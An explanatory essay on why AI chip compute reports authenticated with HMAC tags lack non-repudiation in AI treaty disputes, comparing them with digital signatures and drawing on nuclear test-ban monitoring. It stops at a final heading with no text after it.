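# Loss of non-repudiation in AI chip reports authenticated with message authentication codes

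## Chip reports, authentication tags and digital signatures

A message has non-repudiation if its receiver can prove to others who sent it, even if the sender denies it. Whether an AI chip's reports have this property depends on the cryptography that protects them. A chip can authenticate its reports with a message authentication code (MAC), an algorithm that uses one secret key both to make and to check a short value called a tag. The receiver, who shares the key, can trust the report but cannot prove its origin to others, because anyone who can check a tag can also make one. Digital signatures do not have this limitation. The difference matters for AI treaties, where one state may have to convince others of what a rival's chips have done.

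Three parties recur throughout, all of them states in the simplest case. The host, H, owns the chips that produce the reports. The monitor, M, receives the reports and checks them. The third party, T, had no part in producing or checking a report and still has to judge it, for instance because M accuses H of a breach. T may also be a court or an international organisation. (Some AI papers write "Prover" for the host and "Verifier" for the monitor.)

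### What a chip reports

A chip report is a message from an AI chip about its identity, its software, its location or the amount of computation it has performed. Treaty designers care most about the amount of computation, because the computation used to train a model is a rough proxy for what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. But the figures come from the developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent technical means of checking them under the rules in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

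Some of the hardware for better reports already exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has counters that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and power consumption. Their purpose is debugging, and firmware can reach them, so Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner. Purpose-built metering still needs research and development, and Ansari passes on an estimate of 18 months to four years to build it, then four more years before enough chips carry it. So a count of operations that a treaty could rest on is still a design, while reports about identity and software are routine. (Hardware papers, Ansari's included, also write "MAC" for multiply-accumulate, an arithmetic operation that has nothing to do with authentication.)

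### How attestation works

Attestation is a device's authenticated statement about its own identity and state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the usual model and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. The relying party needs to trust only the verifier. This is convenient inside a company but awkward between states, where T may trust M no more than it trusts H.

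M starts each exchange by picking a nonce, an unpredictable number used only in that exchange, and sending it to the chip. The chip has already recorded its state at start-up, when each layer of software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next layer before handing over control. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel. The chip puts these measurements and the nonce into one message and authenticates it with a key that the measured software cannot reach. M checks the authentication, then checks that the nonce matches the one it sent and that the measurements match the values it expects from approved software.

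The nonce stops H from replaying an old report from a week when the chip's activity was acceptable. It shows M that the chip authenticated the message after M chose the nonce, but as Birkholz and colleagues point out, the values inside may be much older. This matters little for a software version, but it is a real problem for a weekly count, which needs something else to establish its place in the sequence of reports.

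Current AI hardware normally authenticates its reports with a digital signature. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, describes a device with a built-in key pair and a vendor certificate that vouches for it. The device signs its claims, and the verifier checks them against a policy. In *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues specify the format used by Arm, the chip design company. Each message contains a nonce of 32, 48 or 64 bytes, an identifier for the device's key and a hash of each software component, and either a signature or a MAC tag can protect it. The specification advises against the tag because managing secret keys is expensive and complicates the protocols. In *Symmetric key algorithm based Initial Attestation*, an Arm design for the tagged version, Hu warns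 that tags may also make the scheme hard to use where third parties are involved, a concern that matters more for treaties.

Neither an authentication tag nor a digital signature corrects a chip's measurement errors. If the chip's counter misses half the operations, the report will still carry a valid tag or signature.

### Two ways to authenticate a report

A MAC consists of three algorithms.

- Key generation picks a secret key k at random.
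- Tagging takes k and a message m and returns a tag, t = Tag(k, m).
- Checking takes k, m and t, and accepts or rejects. In the common designs it simply computes Tag(k, m) again and compares the result with t.

Every tag the tagging algorithm makes must pass the check. The security requirement is unforgeability, which cryptographers define through a game. CS 161's *Message Authentication Codes (MACs)*, a chapter from a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a version in which a referee picks a random key and keeps it secret. The adversary may request tags for any messages she chooses, up to a reasonable number, and may also submit message-tag pairs to learn whether they are valid. She wins if she submits a valid pair whose message she never asked the referee to tag. The MAC is secure if no feasible strategy gives her more than a negligible chance of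 winning.

The adversary in this game never holds k, so unforgeability protects only against outsiders and does not limit what a key holder can produce.

The most common MAC is HMAC, which builds a tag out of a hash function. Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk designed it in 1996. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) is the US federal standard for it, and Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, drafted the replacement. With the hash function SHA-256, which turns a message of practically any length into 256 bits, the tag is

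HMAC(k, m) = H((k₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ m)).

Here k₀ is the key, padded with zeros to 512 bits; ipad and opad are two fixed constants; ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or), and ‖ joins them end to end. HMAC combines the key with ipad, appends the message and hashes the result. It then combines the key with opad, appends the first hash and hashes again. An outsider would need about 2^256 attempts to find a 256-bit key by brute force. Forging a tag without recovering the key is possible in principle, but Sönmez Turan and Brandão put the security of HMAC-SHA-256 against such forgeries at 128 bits, or roughly 2^128 steps, and nobody has the computing power for either attack.

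In practice the danger is a leaked key, and keys can leak in unexpected ways. Hu derives each device's public identifier by hashing its secret key, and has to hash it twice because HMAC itself hashes any key longer than the hash function's block size once before using it. With such a key, a single hash would have published the value HMAC uses, and anyone who read the identifier could have forged the device's reports.

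A digital signature scheme also has three algorithms, but it uses two keys. Key generation returns a private key and a matching public key. Signing takes the private key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature. The security game is the same as for a MAC, except that the adversary gets the public key at the outset and must still be unable to forge a signature. The signer can therefore publish the public key, which lets anyone check signatures without being able to make them. Bernstein (2003) notes in *Protecting Communications Against Forgery* that anyone can verify a signature, whereas only those who could have created a MAC tag can verify it.

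| | Who can make it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| MAC tag | Every holder of the secret key: the chip and M | Every holder of the secret key: the chip and M |
| Digital signature | The holder of the private key: the chip | Everyone who has the public key: M, H, T and anybody else |

The entry for signatures holds only if T has good reason to believe that the public key belongs to the chip, which the vendor's certificate is meant to provide. If someone could substitute their own key at the factory, signatures that verified correctly would prove nothing about the chip.

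### The running example

Suppose H has promised to keep its training runs below some limit, and M checks once a week. One of H's chips sends M a report with four fields:

m = (chip identity, nonce, counter, operations performed this week).

The nonce is 32 random bytes from M. The counter goes up by one with each report, so M can tell if a week's report is missing. Suppose the counter stands at 57 and the chip has performed 2.4 × 10^20 operations that week. At that rate, about 42,000 chips would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in a week. A real dispute would therefore involve tens of thousands of reports, but one is enough to show the problem.

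The chip computes a 32-byte tag, t = HMAC-SHA-256(k, m), where k is a 256-bit key that it shares with M. It sends m and t through H's network. M recomputes the tag, confirms that the nonce is the one it chose and that report 57 follows report 56, and records the count.

H owns the chip but must not be able to read the MAC key k out of it, or H could forge reports. Birkholz and colleagues require the same of attestation keys in general, and this is hard to achieve when the owner is a state with a good laboratory. Someone also has to get k to both ends. A chip that signs its reports can generate its private key internally and never release it, whereas a MAC key has to exist in at least two places from the start and stay secret in each of them and in transit.

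### Integrity, origin and non-repudiation

People often say that a tag or a signature makes a message "authentic". The word covers three properties, and in this example some of them hold without the others.

Integrity means that nobody has altered the message without authorisation since its creation. If H changes 2.4 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^20 in transit, the tag no longer matches the report and M rejects it. A signature protects integrity equally well.

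Proof of origin to the receiver is a stronger property, meaning that M knows which device the message came from. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its December 2025 draft guidance on key management that a MAC can provide this, but only if the key is unique to one pair of parties and nobody else knows it. M can then reason that only two parties could have made the tag, and since M did not, the chip did. This reasoning fails if a second monitor has the same key, because the tag might have come from that monitor. M also cannot tell H's chips apart if they all share one key.

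Non-repudiation is M's ability to prove a report's origin to T. MAC tags do not provide it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão write that the assurance from a MAC "is not transferable to third parties", unlike the assurance from a signature. M can conclude that the chip made a tag because M knows it did not make the tag itself. T does not know this, since M has the same key and could have made the tag.

Even a signature does not settle a case by itself. NIST distinguishes cryptographic non-repudiation from legal non-repudiation. Cryptography can supply evidence of a message's origin, but a legal finding also depends on other elements. In a treaty dispute, T would presumably want to know who had access to the private key and how the certificate was issued. T can examine these points if the report is signed, but has only M's word if the report is authenticated with a tag.

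### Why use symmetric keys on an AI chip

MACs are a form of symmetric cryptography, in which both sides hold the same secret key. One reason to build symmetric keys into AI chips despite the drawback is size. Hu proposes tags because a device that uses them can leave out the code for signatures, which saves program size and memory on "ultra-constrained devices". This argument is good for tiny sensors but weak for AI chips, given the numbers in a proposal for such chips.

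*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip, each of which stops a piece of essential circuitry unless it has recently received permission. A block generates a nonce and sends it, normally through the chip's owner, to an authorizer such as a regulator or a group of treaty states. The authorizer replies with a licence valid for that nonce. The block checks the licence and adds to a usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation, and the circuitry halts when the allowance reaches zero. In the main design, the block checks a digital signature using a circuit of about 9,000 logic gates, or some 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, so a chip that can fit them should almost certainly have room for a circuit that signs its reports.

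The better reason for using shared secret keys is to guard against quantum computers. NIST expects future quantum computers to break RSA and ECDSA, the most widely used signature algorithms, using Shor's algorithm, which does not work against AES or HMAC. Petrie adds that the quantum-resistant replacements were still under review, and therefore suggests building some blocks without public-key cryptography. These fallback blocks would hold 256-bit keys, shared with the authorizer in advance and burned into antifuses (memory cells that a circuit can write once), and would check licences with AES-256. The drawback is that these blocks store a secret that an attacker could extract, whereas the main design stores none. Petrie would give each block its own secret, so that extracting one does not unlock the others.

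In Petrie's design, the key authenticates licences sent to the chip, not reports from it. A licence only has to convince the chip, so non-repudiation hardly matters and a symmetric key is enough. Petrie mentions reports from the chip only as future work, in the form of a log in which each block attests to the computations it has let through. The draft HMAC standard would forbid authenticating that log with the licence keys already in the antifuses, since a key for message authentication may serve no other purpose, but a second key of the same kind would be easy to add. The audience for the tagged reports may include T, however, so the reason a symmetric key was enough for licences would no longer apply.

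The same goes for physical unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits whose responses to a challenge depend on tiny manufacturing variations. Petrie mentions them as a possible basis for blocks that use no cryptography. If M recognises a chip by comparing its responses with a stored table, that table is also a shared secret, and M could use it to answer in the chip's place.

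## Deciding who has to be convinced

A tag that only M can check is a serious weakness in some disputes but not in others, depending on who has to believe the report. A treaty designer has to decide early who that is, because the factory builds the authentication method into the chip, possibly years before anyone knows what the disputes will be about.

### Four uses of a chip report

In the simplest case, only M needs to be convinced that H is keeping its promise, so a MAC is good enough. But M is a government, and it may also have to convince people at home. The US State Department, for example, reports to Congress every year on other countries' treaty compliance, as Ifft describes in *Witness for the Prosecution*, a survey of how arms control treaties handle violations. Members of Congress would not hold the key, so they could rely on a tagged report only as far as they trusted the agency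 that checked it. That trust is probably enough most of the time.

M may also confront H in private, for instance by telling H that the week's reports add up to a forbidden training run. H's government usually needs no proof, since it knows what its own chips did. The case is harder if the government does not know, say because a company broke the limit without telling it. Because H cannot check the tags, it may then suspect M of inventing the reports. But the reports travelled through H's network, so H can keep copies and check whether M's versions match them. It can also send its own inspectors into the building. Transferable evidence would speed up these checks, but H can manage without it.

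M needs transferable evidence to persuade other states or an international body. T has no access to H's network logs and no right to enter H's data centres, so it has no other way to establish what the tag does not prove.

H also needs transferable evidence to clear itself of a false charge. Suppose the chip actually reported 1.2 × 10^20 operations, and M shows T a version with a matching tag that gives 2.4 × 10^20. H has the genuine message in its logs but cannot show T which version is genuine. With signatures, M could not have produced the false version. A host that intends to comply therefore has a self-interested reason to ask for signatures.

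Signed reports can clear only the chips that send them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the declared uses of computing power from ruling out undeclared ones. If M accuses H of running a hidden data centre, accurate reports from H's known data centres do not refute the accusation.

Signatures also have a drawback for H, because M can show a signed report to anybody and H cannot plausibly disown it. A record of when and how heavily H's chips were used may be commercially or militarily sensitive. H may therefore want proofs that convince a treaty council but would not convince a newspaper that obtained them.

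### What the nuclear test ban chose

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has faced much the same problem since the 1990s, because its monitoring stations stand in states that their data might incriminate. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that 293 of the 321 planned stations had been certified by the end of 2025. The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analyses to the treaty's 187 signatories to assess, so almost every state is a potential T.

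*Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, recommended protecting these data with digital signatures (public-key authentication) when monitoring is multilateral. It also advised applying authentication at all critical stations. A shared key would have been awkward. If only Vienna held a station's key, every state would have to trust Vienna. If all 187 signatories held it, any of them could forge the station's data.

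With signatures, someone still has to vouch for the public keys. A second Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), recommended spreading trust in key management over several parties and authenticating the commands that stations receive. Craft, in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*, designed a key management system that spread trust in this way. By the time of *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), a station needed data authentication to be certified. In the demonstration, a station that samples airborne particles signed its e-mails, and a data centre verified them. The demonstration also included a remote command to replace the station's key pair.

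*Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a set of Sandia slides, describes how the IMS authenticates its data. A security token generates the station's key pair, and the public key is sent through a secure portal to a certificate authority. The resulting certificate is stored in a directory that the Vienna centre and national data centres can access. The station signs each frame, or block, of data with ECDSA and attaches the signature to it. The Vienna centre and the national centres can all check the signatures, so no state has to rely on the Vienna centre's assurance that the data are genuine. The Vienna centre excludes data from event detection if the signature fails verification.

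That last rule would be dangerous for AI chips. A seismic network can ignore a suspect frame because neighbouring stations would record the same explosion, but no neighbouring chip would record the same activity. If M discarded reports that failed the check, H could hide a week of heavy use by corrupting its own reports before they reached M. M would have to treat an invalid report as missing and ask H to explain it.

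Test-ban monitoring also supplements signatures with other checks. The equipment stands in locked vaults or buildings with intrusion switches, and the stations send the switches' status with their data. Analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background signal and compare its readings with the rest of the network. These checks protect against a host country that feeds false vibrations to an intact sensor, which would then sign them correctly. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent would be separate power meters or network taps.

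The stations still use public keys. CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* announces an April 2026 course that teaches station operators to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them on the stations' equipment. The notice doesn't specify an algorithm, so ECDSA, which is vulnerable to quantum computers, is a reasonable guess for 2026 but not documented. The engineering priorities in CTBTO's annual report include station software, calibration and repairable underwater sensors, but no move to post-quantum signatures. CTBTO is also preparing to replace its communications network, but that would not fix any weakness in the signatures, because stations sign their data before sending them.

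In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a poster on the CTBTO's conference site, Mukhortova and Afonin compare HMAC and ECDSA for readings that inspectors send from tablets during an on-site test-ban inspection. HMAC was faster in their benchmark. They recommend it for high-volume routine data and would reserve signatures for critical evidence. They also worry that the inspected state could use signed readings to blackmail the inspectors.

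This division may suit an inspection, where a trained person can often tell which readings matter. It works badly for weekly chip reports, because nobody knows in week 57 that that week's count will be disputed, and by the time of the dispute M holds only a tag.

### How treaties settle compliance disputes

Ifft distinguishes monitoring, which gathers data, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a state is keeping its obligations. A chip report is monitoring data, and what it has to prove depends on who makes that judgement, which varies by treaty.

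A dispute normally starts with a request for clarification. The bilateral nuclear treaties of the Cold War, and START after them, set up commissions to handle such requests, where the parties could discuss classified information in secret. Ifft considers these commissions generally effective, and the START commission issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements. The parties didn't have to convince any outsider, so a report with a MAC tag would have served almost as well as a signed one.

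Inspection comes next if clarification fails. Inspectors may record an "ambiguity", but they typically leave it to governments to decide whether a violation has occurred. Governments have other information and can make the decision away from the missile base being inspected.

The test ban brings in a larger audience even before the inspectors leave home. Under Article IV of the treaty, a state has 48 hours to answer another state's request for clarification, and an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council. The request may rest on the monitoring network's data or on technical information that a state has collected by its own means. An accuser may therefore have to persuade some 30 governments, most of which could not have collected the evidence themselves. (The treaty is not in force, so no state has used the procedure.)

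A council can also refer a case to a higher body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, especially grave cases go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and disputes can be taken to the International Court of Justice. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe does not mention the UN. Ifft points out that the decisions of treaty organisations, unlike those of the Security Council, do not bind member states.

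In principle, each state still judges compliance for itself, but smaller states tend to rely on whatever council or inspectorate the treaty provides. Ifft asks, for example, how Bolivia is to make an informed decision about technical activities in Iran. If the council or inspectorate holds only tagged reports, it has to rely on M in turn.

The argument over Iraq's weapons in 2003 is an example of what happens when outsiders doubt the accuser. The United States promised to give UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection commission, information incriminating Iraq but did not, either because it shared only part of what it had or because the information did not exist. Nobody found the weapons after the invasion. Ifft concludes that most of the world will now find respected international bodies more credible than any single country.

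Signatures would have done little to strengthen the American case against Iraq in 2003. The main problems were whether the evidence existed and what it meant, and a signature can only establish where a message came from. But the episode weakens any scheme in which T must take M's word, because the next M will have to convince people who remember it.

States also have a standing reason to withhold what they know, because disclosure can reveal how they collect intelligence. Ifft mentions two famous disclosures, the reconnaissance pictures that Adlai Stevenson used at the UN during the Cuban missile crisis and the intercepted Soviet communications that the United States released after a fighter shot down a Korean airliner. He expects such cases to stay rare for this reason. M can show signed chip reports to T without revealing a source, because H already knows that its chips send them to M.

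Ifft suggests a compromise for a state that has evidence it cannot disclose: the state points inspectors towards a suspicious site without saying how it found the site. M could use a tagged report in the same way. T would only have to agree that the site deserves a visit, even if it did not believe the report, and the visit might produce evidence that does not depend on M. Such hints carry less weight than open evidence, though Ifft expects that inspectors will learn over time whose hints are worth following.

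### Who would check the reports in current proposals

The main proposals for AI treaties cover how to check chips in more detail than whom the results should convince. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, defines verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. Under this definition, the members do the checking, and a state may be both host and monitor. The political options discussed in the report include whether states should verify directly or through an international institution. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

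One scheme outlined by Harack and colleagues would put narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and run privacy-preserving checks in a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. They do not specify signatures. If both states trust that data centre, they could accept its verdict however the individual chip reports are authenticated, but a third state would have to trust the data centre too. Harack and colleagues cite the internet as proof that cryptographic verification can work across the globe. That example supports using signatures, because a web browser can check a site's certificate without first sharing a secret with the site.

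Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices: network taps, such as flexHEG hardware, and analogue sensors, such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The on-chip layer would build on secure boot and Confidential Computing, a set of hardware features that isolate a workload even from the machine's owner. A scheme built on these features would keep the signatures that current AI chips use unless its designers replaced them.

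T appears briefly in this proposal. Baker and colleagues say that one disadvantage of national intelligence is that it is "harder for third parties to verify". A chip report that only M can check has the same disadvantage, so using MACs in the on-chip layer would give that layer one of the intelligence layer's weaknesses.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. At the rate in the running example, 42 chips would reach the lower threshold in a week, so a dispute might depend on a few dozen reports instead of tens of thousands. The United States and China would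 each verify compliance independently, and would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement.

The plan would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would reduce the number of inspections once the coalition had developed them, so the choice between tags and signatures could wait until that second stage. The agreement is supposed to cover nearly every country eventually, and Scher and colleagues expect to use economic sanctions where other incentives fail. States that join sanctions will want to see evidence, and most of them will not be the United States or China. A shared key might be enough for two capable states that each check for themselves, but it may not be enough to convince these other states.

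*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) also starts from these two countries. It discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The basic case in all of these proposals is states checking one another, so M has to satisfy itself and occasionally confront H. A designer who planned only for that could reasonably choose a MAC, and would discover the lack of non-repudiation at the first public accusation.

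### What governments have agreed so far

The official talks are far from this level of detail. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The passages from the two governments' announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but mention neither chips nor verification.

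The incident channel is the only part that resembles a treaty mechanism. It would let M confront H privately, and tagged reports would be enough for that.

In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Chip reports would also be poorly suited to checking the promise, since nobody can tell from a count of operations whether an officer approved a strike.

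Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree common AI safeguards, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it will seek this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law. The proposed Manchester Compact covers human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). None of this calls for chip reports, but the independent checks could conceivably grow to include them. The reports would then have to convince some twenty governments, which would favour signatures over message authentication codes. The compact may not get that far, as Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations and a very tight timetable.

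Engineers have moved faster than diplomats on AI verification. The hardware company Amodo's post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* says that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes the chips' work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded red team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including the failures.

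### Whether proof to outsiders matters

A sceptic could accept all of the above and still think it matters little, because states rarely decide whether to accuse or punish a rival from one document. They combine satellite images, intercepts, informants' reports and allies' accounts, and weigh the result against trade and the risk of war. Amodo itself expects technical tools to work alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits. A treaty signed now might not use chip reports at all. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

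The diplomatic record gives the sceptic some support. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Although the finding came from an international agency rather than a rival, Ifft notes that neither UN body had acted on it when he wrote. Better authentication would not have helped, and it would not help where everyone agrees on the facts but argues about intentions, as Ifft says can happen with Iran.

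H might also incriminate itself by refusing to cooperate with verification. Baker and colleagues observe that other states may take such a refusal as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. M would then only need to request access where other states could see H refuse.

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel", an approach it calls modest and pragmatic. If the two governments mostly worked in parallel on the safety of their own AI systems, chip reports might have no foreign audience.

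These are good reasons not to expect a signature to decide a dispute, but weaker reasons to do without one. Combined evidence is convincing when its sources are independent, and T has to trust M for a tagged report just as it does for M's intelligence. If T suspects M of inventing its satellite analysis, it will suspect the tagged reports as well, so adding them gains M very little. A signed report depends on the chip and its certificate instead, so it can support M's case even if T distrusts M. The sceptic's argument also concerns accusers and barely applies to H. An innocent host with few allies cannot count on political trust to clear it.

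The sceptic is most nearly right about a treaty between two large powers that have good intelligence services and no intention of involving anyone else. Even then, other states may later need to be convinced. Some of the Cold War commissions had to admit successor states when the Soviet Union broke up, and Scher and colleagues allow for new members on their Executive Council. Once a new member has the chips' certificates, it can check signed reports, including those from before it joined. With MACs, it would need a copy of M's keys, and M would then lose its own proof of origin.

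## Testing what a tagged report proves to an outsider

Suppose M shows T report 57, which has a valid tag and a count of 2.4 × 10^20 operations, and accuses H of breaking the treaty. H replies that the chip performed only 1.2 × 10^20 operations that week and that M made up the report. T cannot use the tag to decide whom to believe.

### How M can forge a report

Assume that H is telling the truth. M needs four steps to forge the report.

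1. M picks 32 random bytes as the nonce, as it does every week.
2. M writes a report m′ with the chip's identity, this nonce, the counter value 57 and a count of 2.4 × 10^20 operations.
3. M computes t′ = HMAC-SHA-256(k, m′) with its own copy of k.
4. M shows m′ and t′ to T.

M does the computation in step 3 every time it checks a genuine report, so it can forge one without extra equipment and without breaking any cryptography.

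HMAC uses no randomness, so a given key and message have exactly one valid tag. If the chip really had performed 2.4 × 10^20 operations and received the same nonce, it would have returned t′, identical in all 32 bytes. The nonce is random whether M forges the report or not, the other fields are the same, and k and m determine the tag. A forged report of the breach therefore follows the same probability distribution as a true one. For any test D that T might run,

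Pr[D(k, m, t) = "genuine" | the chip made the report] = Pr[D(k, m, t) = "genuine" | M forged it].

This holds even if M gives T the key k, because k is an input to D. It also holds if T has unlimited computing power, so a longer key or a better hash function would not help.

The argument assumes that M knows what a genuine report looks like. Here M has 56 earlier reports to copy from and only has to choose one number. A chip could add readings that M cannot predict, such as its hourly temperature, but T would need a separate record of the temperatures to notice that M had invented them.

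The problem is as old as MACs. In the early 1970s Sandia had to authenticate data from seismic stations that would check Soviet compliance with a proposed test ban. The Soviet Union had to be able to read the data, to make sure the stations sent nothing else, but not to forge it. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues devised what is now called a MAC. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* explains that the Soviet Union could still dismiss an incriminating message as an American forgery, and the United States could not disprove it. He thought such a system was good enough if the United States would respond on its own, as it did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union had broken a moratorium, but not if it had to convince the United Nations or NATO.

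Public-key cryptography did not automatically fix this. In the next design that Simmons describes, the United States would put a secret key in the borehole with the sensors and keep a copy, while the Soviet Union and perhaps others received the matching key for checking. Everyone could now check the data, but the United States could still forge them. A signature convinces T only if M does not have the private key. (Simmons went on to construct codes that let an arbiter settle such disputes.)

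### False accusations, false denials and failed defences

M can therefore attribute a false report to H, and H can disown a true one. The usual name for this is the customer-broker scenario (Simmons, *The Practice of Authentication*, 1986). A broker might invent an order to buy shares, or a customer might deny having placed an order that lost money. An outsider sees the same thing in both cases, a valid message that one side affirms and the other denies.

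H needs no technical skill to disown a report. H only has to point out that M has the key, which M cannot dispute. This reply works as well against an honest monitor as against a dishonest one.

If H could have obtained the key k, even a genuine report may not clear it. Suppose H is innocent and has kept a copy of the genuine report, with its count of 1.2 × 10^20 operations. M gives T the key, and T finds that both reports have valid tags. A working chip would not issue two different reports numbered 57, so somebody has forged one of them. If H never had k, it could not have made the lower report, and M had no reason to, so the chip must have made it and H is cleared. But if H could have obtained k, it might have broken the limit and written the lower report afterwards, so T cannot tell which report is genuine.

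So H's defence depends on showing that it does not have the key, k, which is difficult. Baker and colleagues call a chip's key secure if the host cannot read or overwrite it without leaving evidence of tampering. An inspector who found the chip intact would therefore support H's case. But k also passed through a factory and is stored on M's computers, and H might have stolen it from either place. M could weaken H's defence by announcing that somebody had broken into M's servers, which H could hardly disprove.

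H also needs M's cooperation, since T cannot check H's copy without k. M could refuse to hand over the key, or supply a different key and a matching tag so that only M's report passed the check. If T had a trustworthy factory list of the double-hashed device identifiers in Hu's design, it could detect a false key by hashing the key from M and comparing the result with the list.

### How much T should believe

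A numerical example shows how little the tag contributes. Suppose T starts out 30% confident that H has cheated. If H did cheat, M would show T an incriminating report with probability 0.9. If H is innocent, M would forge such a report with probability f. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the report T should believe that H cheated with probability

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × f) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7f).

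T can also learn something if M shows no report, in which case the probability is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.7(1 − f)).

| Chance that M would forge a report if H is innocent (f) | T's belief that H cheated, after seeing a report | T's belief that H cheated, if M shows none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.27 / 0.90 = 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.27 / 0.62 = 44% | 8% |
| 0.001 | 0.27 / 0.2707 = 99.7% | 4% |

The result depends on f, which measures M's honesty. If M would accuse H just as readily whether or not H had cheated, T learns nothing from the report and stays at 30%. If M would almost never lie, T can be nearly certain, but it could be nearly as certain if M stated the number without a tag. M can compute a tag in a fraction of a second, so attaching one doesn't make lying any harder and adds nothing to M's credibility.

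The tag does protect M from being fooled by somebody else. If T thinks M is honest but careless, T may be reassured to hear that M checks a tag on every report. But then T is relying on M's statement that it made the check, and seeing the tag would give T no further evidence.

More reports do not help either. Suppose f is 0.5 and M presents ten tagged reports from ten chips. T should still be 44% confident that H cheated, because a monitor willing to forge one report can forge ten, or 42,000, with the keys it already has. If T treated the reports as ten independent pieces of evidence, it would wrongly become more than 99% confident.

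With signatures, f depends on M's abilities as well as its honesty. Suppose M would gladly forge a report, but there is only one chance in a thousand that it has obtained the chip's private key or a false certificate. Then f is at most 0.001, and a signed report takes T to at least 99.7% even though T does not trust M at all. (This ignores faults in the chip's counter.)

### M's reputation

The damage to M's reputation if it were caught forging a report is a reasonable argument for a small f, and between close allies it may be enough. But this risk deters M only if someone might discover the forgery. Suppose M gains G if T believes a false report, loses L if it is found out, and expects to be found out with probability q. M then expects to benefit from forging if G is greater than qL. Since nothing in the report can reveal the forgery, q depends entirely on other evidence, such as an inspection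 or a leak from M's government. M would also risk its reputation by lying in an untagged statement, so the tag gives T no additional protection.

Banks have similarly asked to be trusted on their own records. Murdoch and Anderson's *Security Protocols and Evidence* quotes a 2002 submission to the EU in which Barclays explained that its contracts made its records conclusive evidence except for obvious errors. Under a 2005 draft of the EU's payment rules, by contrast, a bank's record that somebody had used a card or other payment instrument would not have been enough by itself to prove that the customer had authorised the payment. The final version, from 2007, says only that such a record is "not necessarily" sufficient. Treaty drafters could adopt the stricter 2005 wording for tagged reports, so that M would at least know in advance that it will need other evidence.

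### Other evidence

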